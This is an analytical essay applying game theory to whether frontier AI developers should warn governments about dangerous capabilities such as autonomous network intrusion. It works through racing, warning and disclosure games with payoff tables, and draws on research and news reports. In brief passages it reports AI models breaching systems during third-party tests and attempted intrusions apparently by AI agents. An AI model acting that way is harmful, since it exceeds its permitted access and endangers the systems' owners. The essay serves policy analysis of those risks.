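# Whether an AI developer should tell governments about dangerous capabilities before its competitors do: the game theory

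## The decision, the players and the game theory needed

Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general models of their day, test them before release. These tests sometimes reveal a dangerous capability, which is something the model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as breaking into defended networks or helping to make a biological weapon. At first, only the developer knows. Whether it should tell a government, and whether it should do so before its competitors do, depends on what capabilities those competitors have, what they will disclose and how the government will respond. Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, and researchers have applied it to competition in AI for about a decade.

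In one example, a developer's tests show that an unreleased model can break into a defended network without human help. Two rivals train similar models. The developer does not know whether either rival's model has the same capability, and the rivals do not know what the developer has found.

The case is realistic. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), two OpenAI models solved the hardest simulated network attack that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had designed. One needed just over five hours for a test that took five months to build. The simulated network had no human defenders, and the models ran without their usual safeguards, so the result doesn't show what would happen against an alert security team.

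### Four options, four players

The developer can stay silent, report in confidence to its home government (the one with legal authority over it), tell its rivals, or publish.

Staying silent protects the developer's lead and keeps attackers from learning what has become possible. If no rival is close, it may also be the safest choice for everybody, because a government can't leak what it hasn't been told. But if a careless rival is three months behind, hospitals and power companies lose three months in which they could have been fixing their systems.

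A confidential report turns those months into lead time, the interval between a government learning of a capability and the capability spreading to rivals or attackers. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for a US reporting system, describes almost exactly this case. A developer finds a hacking capability before deployment, and a government coordinator passes the report to the agencies that defend critical infrastructure, which use the capability for defence. The proposal also acknowledges that people who find such capabilities have several reasons not to report them. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported that the White House had settled a voluntary framework for testing what advanced models can do. This means a channel of sorts already exists, though it is distinct from a law that compels reports.

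Telling rivals would let the three companies fix weaknesses together or agree to slow down, but it would also show competitors where to look for the same capability. Publication reaches every defender and attacker on the same day, which favors attackers because exploiting a flaw takes less work than building and testing a patch. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models release decisions using that asymmetry and finds that defenders' welfare depends on the gap between their capability and the attackers', not on the absolute level of either. Giving defenders the AI model early creates such a gap, and was the developer's best choice in 80 to 95 percent of the paper's simulation runs. Those percentages rest on elicited estimates, so they deserve less weight than the mechanism. A confidential report to the government can also give defenders a head start, provided the government passes the news on to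 them quickly.

The developer wants to earn revenue, keep its lead and have a say in whatever rules follow. Its staff may also not want to hurt anyone. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) often treat companies as pure profit-seekers, but only as a worst case that they say they do not find plausible. Rival developers want to catch up and would hate to live under rules written around another company's model. The home government wants time to defend its networks, but it also wants its own companies to stay ahead, and these aims conflict when defence requires delay.

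A rival state wants to avoid falling behind, and it has means that a commercial competitor lacks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that AI companies cannot currently stop a well-resourced state from stealing a model, and that a state facing defeat in the race might turn to sabotage. That gives the developer a reason to tell few people, even when it trusts its own government.

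### Three different things to disclose

"Telling the government" can mean telling it that a capability exists, how the developer achieved it, or that an incident has occurred. The incentives differ for each.

Knowing that the capability exists gives a government most of what it needs to start preparing. Disclosing this reveals comparatively little, though it does tell rivals that the capability is achievable and that searching for it is worthwhile. Outsiders cannot inspect an unreleased model, so the developer can withhold the news with little risk of being contradicted. It may also have reasons to boast. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that on April 7, 2026, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit flaws that had been in widely used software for nearly two decades. The announcement advertised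 the product and also prompted the Trump administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper.

The method behind a dangerous capability is what gives the developer its lead. The developer has almost no private reason to share it, an attacker could use it to reproduce the capability, and a government can patch networks without it. One theoretical argument does support sharing. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, shows that if every lab published its capability findings at once, no lab could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. As Gan acknowledges, labs publish late and incompletely in practice. Publication also reaches foreign rivals.

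An incident has already happened, often on somebody else's machines, so the news may come out whatever the developer does. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) includes a case in which Transluce, an outside research lab, found attempts to break into a Canadian government website and itself reported them to Ottawa, though it could not confidently tie them to OpenAI's agents. By reporting an incident, the developer also admits to customers and courts that it lost control of something, whereas a capability report mainly shows them that the product is strong.

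One would expect companies to delay disclosure, and some evidence supports this. In late July 2026, Irregular, a firm that tests models, told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had breached systems during its tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the four companies disclosed this separately, with Google last.

### Nash equilibrium, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

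In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the developer's payoff and the second is its rival's. Higher is better.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Suppose two developers must each pick a format for reporting capabilities to the government. Each prefers its own format, but both do better if they pick the same one.

| | Rival uses format 1 | Rival uses format 2 |
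|---|---|---|
| **Developer uses format 1** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Developer uses format 2** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Both using format 1 is an equilibrium. The rival likes this outcome less, but switching alone would lower its payoff from 2 to 1. Both using format 2 is an equilibrium for the same reason. The concept can therefore be used to identify which outcomes are stable, but not to predict which of them will occur. A stable outcome may also be a bad one.

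A single model works for the other two games. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the US research organisation RAND, describes two countries that each choose ordinary or accelerated development. The same arithmetic applies to two companies. The first player to reach artificial general intelligence gets A, and the other gets B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other has a smaller chance, x, of being first. If either player accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

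Suppose A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25. If both hold back, each expects 50 + 10 = 60. If only one accelerates, with a shared cost of 10, it expects 75 + 5 − 10 = 70 and the other expects 25 + 15 − 10 = 30.

| Shared cost 10 | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer holds back** | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| **Developer accelerates** | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The developer does better by accelerating whatever the rival does, getting 70 instead of 60 if the rival holds back and 50 instead of 30 if the rival accelerates. The same is true for the rival, so both accelerate and get 50 each, although both would get 60 if they held back. A promise to hold back doesn't change this, because each would break it even if certain that the other would keep it.

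Now raise the shared cost to 30 and leave everything else alone.

| Shared cost 30 | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer holds back** | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| **Developer accelerates** | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

This is a stag hunt, or assurance game, named after the story of hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. A player now does best to hold back if its rival holds back (60 against 50), but still does best to accelerate if its rival accelerates (30 against 10), since the danger is there anyway. Both holding back and both accelerating are equilibria, and doubt about each other keeps the players from reaching the better one, where both hold back.

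### Private information and belief updating

The tables assume that everybody knows the payoffs, but in the running example nobody does. The developer's test results are private information (something only one player knows). The developer also has to guess what its rivals have.

The developer can use Bayes' rule to revise its guess about whether its rivals have the capability. Suppose it has two rivals and gives each a 40 percent chance of having it, independently of the other. The chance that at least one has it is then 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 64 percent. Then one rival postpones a release on security grounds, as Anthropic did for six weeks according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Suppose a company with the capability would postpone 60 percent of the time and a company without it 20 percent. Out of 100 companies like this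 rival, 40 would have the capability, and 24 of those would postpone. Of the 60 without it, 12 would postpone. The developer should now put the chance that this rival has the capability at 24 in 36, or two thirds, which raises the chance that at least one rival has it to 80 percent. The independence assumption is questionable because rivals use similar methods, and the developer's own discovery is already evidence about whether they have made it too.

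Anything observable can prompt such a revision. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) counts anything a company observably says, does or leaves unsaid as a signal, and stresses the importance of how hard the signal is to fake. Postponing a release costs money, so it is more informative than a press statement.

The outcome of a stag hunt also depends on what each player believes the other will do. Askell and colleagues write p for the probability that the other side cooperates, and ask how high it must be for cooperating to be the better choice. With the RAND payoffs, accelerating gains a player (0.5 − x)(A − B) in expected prize, here 20, and brings on the shared cost c only if the rival would otherwise have held back. Holding back is therefore better when p is greater than 20 divided by c. The developer must be more than two-thirds sure that its rival will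 hold back if the shared cost is 30, and more than 40 percent sure if it is 50. If the shared cost is 10, accelerating is better however much the developer trusts its rival, so the game is again a prisoner's dilemma.

### Common hazard

The shared cost c is a crude way to represent a common hazard, a risk of disaster that falls on all competitors whoever causes it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) represents it more exactly. In its model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. When the leading firm's capability exceeds that knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits could happen at any moment, and its likelihood can grow with the gap.

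Competitors neglect such a hazard, as factories neglect smoke, because others bear much of the harm. Suppose three developers each have 100 in future profits at stake, and one can speed up in a way that is worth 4 to it but adds two percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would ruin all three. It goes ahead because its own expected loss is only 2. The expected loss to the three together is 6, which exceeds the gain of 4 even without counting harm to the public.

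Gan tries to estimate the size of the effect. In that calibration, three racing labs pass through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. These figures are not a forecast, because the inputs come from a scenario that assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Under these assumptions, labs hurry mostly because they want to win. Removing the contest for first place, while leaving the neglected hazard in, closes over 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. That share falls to 69 percent if the assumed risk is 25 percent, and the contest also accounts for less of the gap if the hazard problem is removed first.

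### Which game is the AI race?

Axios calls the situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma", and the lab employees whose petition it describes say that any lab that slowed down alone would lose too much. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model, at least for states racing to build a superintelligence. States race because they expect the winner to gain a decisive military advantage, but a system powerful enough to overwhelm armies would also be disastrous to lose control of, and racing to build it raises the risk of war. Given these dangers, each state would rather hold back if it believed the other would too, which makes the race an assurance game.

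The RAND model shows what the two camps disagree about. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and an assurance game when it is smaller. Katzke and Futerman in effect argue that c grows with A, a link that Abraham and colleagues leave out and list among their model's limits. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the size of A − B. They argue that a rival only slightly behind may not be at the leader's mercy and can catch up by stealing or copying. They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint, and conclude that racing is no longer dominant. This slightly overstates their case, because racing in the revised table is still never worse than holding back, and is better if the other side races. Their figures therefore put the race on the border between the two games.

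In other models too, the answer depends on how large the danger is. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the hazard is low, only pacing (holding development to a speed that safety work can match) is stable when it is high, and either can be stable in between. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, adds the distance between the players. The temptation to race is strongest when they are nearly level. When the gap is wide and the danger is moderate, the leader may pause while the laggard keeps racing.

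A bleaker possibility is that both players are better off racing, so there is no dilemma. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both cut corners earn 2 each per round, and two careful players earn 1 each. Mutual restraint is better for both only if the maximum risk of losing everything is above about 13 percent.

The appropriate game also depends on which decision is being modelled. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI systems, classifies capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Disclosure is a different decision. When several developers could each give the warning, it may be a volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone benefits if one player makes a sacrifice, and each hopes another will do so.

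The dispute matters in practice to the developer with the hacking model, because good information about what rivals intend can be enough to slow everyone down in an assurance game, but is useless in a prisoner's dilemma until somebody, most likely a government, changes the payoffs. The developer's own news can also make rivals either more cautious or more eager to race. A rival that hears a model can break into defended networks may conclude that either the danger or the prize is greater than it thought.

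## Warning first, or waiting for a rival to warn

A warning also helps the developers that didn't give it. If one developer tells the government that its model can break into defended networks, and power companies then fix their systems, the fixes also protect against attacks that use a rival's model. Each developer therefore wants someone to give the warning but would rather a rival did, unless being first brings a reward.

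### Two developers

Suppose two developers have both found the capability. If either warns the government, each gains a benefit B, because the government prepares and the shared hazard falls. A developer that warns loses c through scrutiny, delayed releases and the risk that the news leaks to competitors. The first to warn may also gain a private first-mover premium f, such as influence over the rules that follow. If both warn at once, they split the premium. If neither warns, both get 0. The payoffs below are illustrative, since nobody has measured B, c or f for a real developer.

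| | Rival warns | Rival stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer warns** | B − c + f/2, B − c + f/2 | B − c + f, B |
| **Developer stays silent** | B, B − c + f | 0, 0 |

If the rival warns, the developer gets B by staying silent and B − c + f/2 by warning, so it should warn only if f/2 is greater than c. If the rival stays silent, the developer gets nothing by staying silent and B − c + f by warning, so it should warn if c is less than B + f. That leaves three possibilities:

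- If f/2 is greater than c, warning is the dominant choice, meaning that it is better whatever the rival does. Both developers warn.
- If c lies between f/2 and B + f, one warns and the other waits.
- If c is greater than B + f, silence is dominant and nobody warns.

With B = 10, c = 4 and a large premium of 10, a developer whose rival warns gets 11 by warning too and 10 by staying silent. If the rival stays silent, the developer gets 16 by warning and 0 otherwise. Cutting the premium to 2 produces the middle case.

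| B = 10, c = 4, f = 2 | Rival warns | Rival stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer warns** | 7, 7 | 8, 10 |
| **Developer stays silent** | 10, 8 | 0, 0 |

Both outcomes with a single warner are Nash equilibria. The government is warned in either case, but each developer prefers that its rival do it, and if both wait, neither warns. With a premium of 6, a lone warner gets 12 and the silent developer gets 10, so each developer would rather be the one that warns, although they would get only 9 each if both warned.

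In the third case, let f = 0, B = 3 and c = 4. A lone warner gets −1 and its rival gets 3, so neither warns and both get 0. A single warning would give the pair a total of 3 + 3 − 4 = 2. The rival could pay the warner anything between 1 and 3 and leave both better off, or they could file one report together and share its cost, which would give each of them 1. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma because two separate warnings would leave both at −1. The developers lack a way to share the cost of one warning. A penalty of more than 1 for staying silent would also lead at least one of them to warn.

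B leaves out everyone else's gains, so staying silent would still be each developer's best choice here even if hospitals and their patients gained a thousand times as much.

### What being first is worth

The premium could be a hearing when officials draft rules, or a reputation that wins government contracts. Fear of coming second has much the same effect. Suppose that when one developer warns and its rival stays silent, officials write the rules around the first developer's model, and the silent one loses g. Warning is then dominant when f/2 + g exceeds c. With c = 4 and f = 2, a loss of 4 is enough to make both developers warn.

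Releasing a model first is also profitable, which discourages warning. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two companies whose products improve with time, but the first to release takes the larger share of the market. Both release earlier than a monopolist would, and the bigger the advantage of being first, the earlier they release. For example, suppose quality approaches its ceiling at a rate of 1 a year, the companies discount future profits at 10 percent a year, and the first to release gets 60 percent of the market. By Qi's equations, a monopolist would then release after about 29 months and two rivals after less than nine. The paper is preliminary and has not been peer reviewed.

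If a warning delays the release, the developer may lose its place in that competition, and this could easily be the largest part of c. For a confidential report that doesn't delay the release, c is much smaller. A large premium for warning might lead developers competing to be first to report results they hadn't checked properly.

### More than two developers

With more players and no premium, the middle case becomes the volunteer's dilemma. Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) linked the game to research on why bystanders fail to help in an emergency. With n developers, the game has n equilibria in which exactly one warns and the others wait. To reach one, the developers have to settle which of them will warn.

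If the developers can't talk and nothing distinguishes them, the usual prediction is a symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which each stays silent with the same probability, q. A developer will choose at random only if both options have the same expected value. Warning yields B − c for certain. Silence yields B unless all n − 1 others are silent too, which happens with probability q^(n−1). Setting B − c equal to B(1 − q^(n−1)) gives q^(n−1) = c/B, so q = (c/B)^(1/(n−1)). The chance that nobody warns is q^n, or (c/B)^(n/(n−1)).

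| Developers (B = 10, c = 4) | Chance that each stays silent | Chance that nobody warns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 16% |
| 3 | 63% | 25% |
| 5 | 80% | 32% |
| 10 | 90% | 36% |

Adding developers raises the chance that nobody warns, towards a limit of c/B, or 40 percent, because each developer's greater reliance on the others outweighs the extra chances of a warning. The developers don't gain from waiting. Diekmann pointed out that the average payoff in this equilibrium is no higher than the 6 a player could get by volunteering every time.

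A modest premium makes it much less likely that neither developer warns. With f = 2, the same calculation gives each of the two a 27 percent chance of staying silent, and the chance that both do falls from 16 to about 7 percent.

A developer is also more likely to warn if it doubts that its rival has the capability. The calculation assumes that both developers know the other has it, and a developer that hasn't found the capability can't warn about it. Suppose each of two developers has found the capability and thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the other has too. The other then has at least a 60 percent chance of staying silent, which is above c/B, so warning is always the better choice. If that 40 percent rises to two thirds, a developer with the capability warns 90 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent when each is sure about the other. A developer that believes only it has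 the capability can't rely on a rival to warn, but it may also expect the capability to take longer to spread, which lowers B.

### Waiting uses up the lead time

Real developers can revisit the decision over time. They can wait a month to see whether someone else warns the government, but the lead time shrinks while they wait.

Suppose B starts at 10 and falls by 2 for every month without a warning, with c still at 4 and no premium. After three months B has fallen to 4, so warning no longer brings a net gain. By waiting a month, a developer saves 4 if its rival warns in that month and loses 2 if it doesn't. The developer is indifferent between warning and waiting when the rival's chance of warning in any given month is one third, since 4 × 1/3 equals 2 × 2/3. In this equilibrium, somebody warns in the first month 56 percent of the time and in the second or third month 36 percent of the time.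 About 9 percent of the time, nobody ever warns.

Total silence is rarer than in the single choice (9 percent instead of 16), but the warning comes late more than a third of the time. The less urgent the danger looks, the longer the developers wait. If B falls by only 0.5 a month, each developer warns with a probability of one in nine per month, and the chance that either warns in the first month is 21 percent.

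### Evidence from the laboratory

Economists and sociologists have tested the volunteer's dilemma many times, mostly on students playing for small sums. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) cites evidence that players volunteer less often in bigger groups, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that bigger groups are more likely to end up with no volunteer, but the paper reports that experiments typically fail to find this effect.

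Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that the share of groups without a volunteer fell as groups grew. They attribute this to noise in people's choices. People tend to choose the better option but don't always do so, which pulls the volunteering rate towards 50 percent. In a big group, where the equilibrium rate is low, noise raises the rate, and one volunteer is enough. A statistics textbook chapter called *Application* refits their data and puts the volunteering rate at 67 percent in pairs, 31 percent in groups of six and 20 percent in groups of twelve. At those rates, nobody would volunteer in about 11 percent of pairs and 7 percent of groups of twelve. In the noise-free equilibrium, the share without a volunteer would instead rise from 6 percent of pairs to 22 percent of groups of twelve.

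This is less reassuring for AI than it looks, because the encouraging results come mostly from large groups and there are only a handful of frontier developers. In *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker 2018), 648 people played once, in groups of three to about a hundred, for a benefit of 10 euros. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer. Among groups of three, only 67 percent did when volunteering cost 5 euros, and 41 percent when it cost 8.

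Kopányi-Peuker also describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which players could wait. Groups of three had two minutes, and the round ended as soon as one person invested. Someone invested in about 84 percent of groups, but in about two thirds of those cases they did so only in the last moments. If developers behaved like that, the government would usually hear about the capability with very little time to prepare.

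Developers also differ in how much they would lose by warning. In the mixed equilibrium with two players, the one that would lose less is, counterintuitively, less likely to warn. This is because each player's chance of holding back depends on how much the other would lose, and must leave the other indifferent between warning and waiting. *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Diekmann, 1993) gives the example of three people watching somebody drown, only one of whom can swim, where the non-swimmers are more likely to attempt a rescue in the mixed equilibrium.

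Students whom Diekmann tested at the University of Mannheim acted more sensibly than the equilibrium predicts. In one condition the benefit was 100, and volunteering cost one player 10 and the other 50. In equilibrium, the low-cost player holds back 50 percent of the time and the high-cost player 10 percent. In the experiment, low-cost players held back 5 percent of the time and high-cost players 81 percent. Both could see who ought to act. This fits the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, which is that when several equilibria are possible, people settle on the one that stands out.

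When volunteering had the same cost (50) for every player, 39 percent did not volunteer in the two-person game and 72 percent did not in the five-person game, compared with theoretical predictions of 50 and 84 percent. Diekmann didn't match the players up, but random grouping would have left 15 percent of pairs and 19 percent of groups of five without a volunteer.

Players also failed to coordinate on the low-cost player in larger groups with a smaller difference in cost. Among five players, one with a cost of 40 and four with a cost of 50, the low-cost player did not volunteer 70 percent of the time, compared with only 44 percent for the others. So a developer that obviously has little to lose by warning, perhaps because it already works closely with the government, will probably end up doing it, and its rivals will benefit without having to warn. Where the differences are slight or hidden,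 no developer is the obvious one to warn.

The percentages for students shouldn't be assumed to hold for companies. A student decides alone in a few minutes, with about the price of a lunch at stake. A company has lawyers and investors who will look for reasons to wait, though it also has employees who may feel strongly that it should warn the government. Goeree and colleagues found that some people were consistently much more willing to volunteer than others. If one company were that willing, its warning would be enough for the whole industry.

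### When one warning is not enough

In the game so far, one warning is enough to make the government act. In practice it may not be, since officials may suspect a company of exaggerating what its product can do. If they act only when a second developer confirms the warning, a developer that warns alone loses c and gains nothing.

| B = 10, c = 4, two warnings needed | Rival warns | Rival stays silent |
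|---|---|---|
| **Developer warns** | 6, 6 | −4, 0 |
| **Developer stays silent** | 0, −4 | 0, 0 |

This is a stag hunt. If p is the probability that the rival will warn, warning has an average payoff of pB − c and silence has a payoff of zero, so the developer should warn only if p is greater than c/B, here 40 percent. If one warning is enough, the developer should instead warn only if p is less than 1 − c/B, here 60 percent.

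Confidence that the rival will warn therefore has opposite effects in the two games. A developer that is 80 percent sure its rival will warn should stay silent if one warning is enough, but warn if two are needed. At 30 percent, it should do the reverse. Before working out what its rival will do, the developer needs to know how much evidence its government requires.

With more developers, the decision depends on how likely one developer's warning is to make the difference. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013) describes a game in which at least k of N players must volunteer, and those who do bear the loss even if too few join them. Suppose there are five developers and the government needs two warnings. One developer's warning matters only if exactly one of the other four also warns. If each of the four warns with probability p, the chance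 of that is 4p(1 − p)³, which is at most about 42 percent. With c/B at 40 percent, warning is worthwhile only if p is between about 18 and 32 percent. At lower values, the developer is too likely to be the only one warning, and at higher values, the others are too likely to provide enough warnings without it.

Talking would help in both games. Two developers could agree to report on the same day, so neither risks reporting alone, or, where one report is enough, they could take turns. Diekmann concluded in 1985 that the volunteer's dilemma has a definite answer to what a rational player should do only if the players can communicate freely.

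### Where the benefit comes from

Everything above depends on the size of B, which is the chance that attackers will get the capability anyway, times the harm to the developer if they do, times the share of that harm that a warning prevents. If the chance is 80 percent, the harm is 25 and the warning prevents half of it, B is 10. But a warning can also leak to attackers and speed them up. Leaks to competitors are part of c, but a leak to attackers hurts everyone, so it is subtracted from B. If this reduces the benefit by 2 on average, B is 8, and with c = 4 it is still worthwhile for somebody to warn.

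Now suppose the chance that attackers get the capability anyway is only 10 percent. The benefit falls to 1.25, and subtracting 2 for leaks makes B negative. Silence is then best for the developer, the rival and the public. This is the strongest argument for secrecy, and it depends on a factual claim about how soon others will find the same capability.

Security researchers have faced a similar choice for decades. Someone who finds a flaw in widely used software can tell the vendor (the company that makes it), and must then decide how long to wait before telling the public. *The Oracle's Gambit* builds on the economics of vulnerability disclosure, the study of that decision. In the standard model, published by Arora, Telang and Xu in 2008, a coordinator sets a deadline for publication and the vendor decides when to release a patch. Immediate publication exposes users before a patch exists,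 and endless secrecy lets the vendor delay the patch, so the best deadline lies in between. The industry settled on 90 days, sometimes with 30 more.

Other work in the field gives less support to disclosure. In 2005, Rescorla found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing flaws made software much better. In a 2010 model by Choi, Fershtman and Gandal, an update protects only the users who install it, while the announcement helps attackers work out what the flaw was. In Canann's 2019 model, where the attacker wants to make money, disclosure makes people better off only if unknown flaws are so cheap to find that the attacker would strike anyway, and only if enough users install the patch.

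Canann's two conditions apply well to a warning about AI. A warning is worth giving if attackers will soon have the capability anyway and if defenders will act on the warning. AI makes the first condition more likely to hold by making flaws easier to find. This also weakens the older case for keeping a flaw private for 90 days, which depended on attackers not already knowing about the flaw and needing time to turn a patch into an attack. *The Oracle's Gambit* cites evidence that the time needed has fallen from days or weeks to hours.

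### The Oracle's Gambit: how much lead time is worth

*The Oracle's Gambit*, due to appear on October 26, 2026 at GameSec, a conference on game theory and security, models this as a decision about when to release an AI system. The players are an AI lab, a defender and an attacker.

The lab moves first, and can release a new model to everybody at once, give it to the defender some weeks before the attacker, or withhold it from both. The defender and the attacker then compete over one or more software flaws for 48 weekly rounds. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it, or else work backwards from the defender's patch. Each step except shipping has some chance of succeeding each week, and that chance is higher for the player with the better AI model. Once the attacker is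 ready, it can strike every week, but the damage shrinks as users install the patch.

The paper solves this contest backwards from the last week for each possible head start. The lab then picks the head start that maximises the defender's welfare minus a penalty for each week of delay.

Nobody can observe the weekly probabilities directly, so the paper uses estimates from a panel of language models, in which GPT-5.1 played five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each expert read the results of hacking and programming tests and estimated the probabilities for five AI models, from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview. For the speed at which users install patches, the paper uses industry data showing that a flaw takes an average of 63 days to fix. It treats this as nine weeks from shipping a patch to protecting everyone.

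The panel's average rates imply the following average times for a single flaw, excluding attackers who copy from the patch. The older model is Claude Opus 4.6 and the newer one is Mythos Preview.

| Who has which model | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| **Both have the older model** | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| **Both have the newer model** | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
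| **Only the defender has the newer model** | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving both sides the newer AI model speeds both up, but the attacker gets further ahead because it has fewer steps to complete. In the paper's full model, moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 per week and barely changes the defender's welfare (from −13.8 to −13.2, where 0 would mean no damage or cost). The paper's main finding is that the defender gains more from getting the newer AI model first. When the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker still has Opus 4.6, the defender's welfare improves to −9.5 and attacks fall to 0.26 per week.

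The best head start works out to about 12 weeks if there is one flaw to fix and 24 weeks if there are two. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which the paper treats as a real example of this strategy.

The model has no option for warning the government without early access, but the rates still give an idea of such a warning's value. If the developer says only that the capability exists, the defender still has its older tools and the attacker finishes first, as in the first row of the table. The warning may prompt defenders to start sooner, but it doesn't make them faster. If the developer also lists the flaws that its model found, the defender can skip the search and ship a patch in about 8.6 weeks even with the older AI model, well ahead of the attacker. B therefore depends heavily on what the developer hands over with the warning,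 and on whether the government passes it to the people who write patches.

### Limits of the model

Some of the simplifications matter little to the main finding. The model assumes the defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which real defenders can't, so it overstates the defender's strength under every release policy. It also assumes the attacker cares only about doing damage, so it gives an upper bound on harm.

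The estimated rates are a more serious weakness. The paper tests its result by varying the rates within the range of the panel's disagreement, but the panel is one language model in five roles, so its disagreement with itself is a poor measure of how wrong it might be. The attacker has fewer steps because of how software gets fixed, regardless of the panel's estimates. But the number of weeks does depend on those estimates, and the paper cautions against reading it as a precise duration.

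The lab's loss from delay is also an assumption. No public data exist on it, so the authors tried a range of values and settled on 0.05 a week, a value at which a limited head start is better than both immediate release and no release. They also assume the lab counts the defender's welfare in full. The 24-week head start with two flaws improves that welfare by 3.48, while the lab loses 24 × 0.05 = 1.2. A lab that counted only a third of the improvement would gain 1.16, less than it loses, and would do better to release immediately than to wait the 24 weeks, although a shorter head start might still be worthwhile. This is the problem of B and c again, and the authors acknowledge that a lab may choose less delay than would be best for society.

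The model also leaves out competing labs, which the authors list as future work. This is the most important omission for a developer deciding whether to warn. If a careless rival is three months behind and releases an equivalent model to everybody, attackers catch up after about 13 weeks whatever the first developer does. That leaves just enough time for a 12-week head start, but not for a 24-week one. If the developer spends the first month waiting for its rival to warn, there is no longer enough time for even a 12-week head start.

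## What silence tells a government and rivals

While a developer waits for a rival to warn governments, others can draw conclusions from its silence. If officials know that the developer has tested its newest model for hacking ability but published nothing, they may suspect that it didn't like the results. In the early 1980s, economists worked out when such suspicion is strong enough to force disclosure.

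### How silence unravels

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied a seller who knows how good a product is and a buyer who doesn't. Both concluded that the seller will disclose everything that matters to the buyer, even if the product is poor and no competitor sells a better one. Economists call this unraveling. It rests on four premises:

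- The buyer can check what the seller says. The seller can be vague or say nothing, but can't lie.
- Disclosure is free.
- The buyer knows that the seller knows the quality.
- The buyer is sceptical, and assumes that a seller who holds something back has a reason.

Grossman's example is a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. If the label promises at least six, the buyer can conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the box has no label, the buyer should assume it is empty.

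Suppose five developers have models with danger levels from 1 to 5. The government knows there is one developer at each level, but not which developer is at which level. It delays each model's release by one month per level of danger it expects. Assume for now that developers can prove their level for free.

| Developers still silent | Delay for a silent developer | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
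| **Levels 1 to 5** | 3 months | Levels 1 and 2 |
| **Levels 3 to 5** | 4 months | Level 3 |
| **Levels 4 and 5** | 4.5 months | Level 4 |
| **Level 5** | 5 months | Nobody |

The most dangerous developer gets a five-month delay whether or not it discloses its capabilities, so it can't hide anything by staying silent. The rows are steps in an argument that everyone can work through in advance, so they needn't happen one after another.

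Smith's Stanford lecture slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, give a short proof that no other outcome is stable. The audience treats every silent firm as average for the silent group. Unless those firms are all alike, some are better than the group's average and would gain by disclosing.

None of the four premises holds reliably for AI. If they all did, a government would need a law against false statements but no law to compel disclosure.

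### Proving that a model is safe

A developer can prove that its model can break into a network by having it do so in front of an evaluator. But a failed attempt doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability, because someone with better tools or more patience might have gotten it to succeed. The model of testing in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) therefore treats the highest level of danger that tests detect as a lower bound on the true level.

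So the developer can prove that its model is at level 3 or higher, but not that it is at level 3 or lower. In the table, unraveling starts when the developers at levels 1 and 2 prove how safe their models are. If they can't, all five developers stay silent, and the government expects level 3 from each of them.

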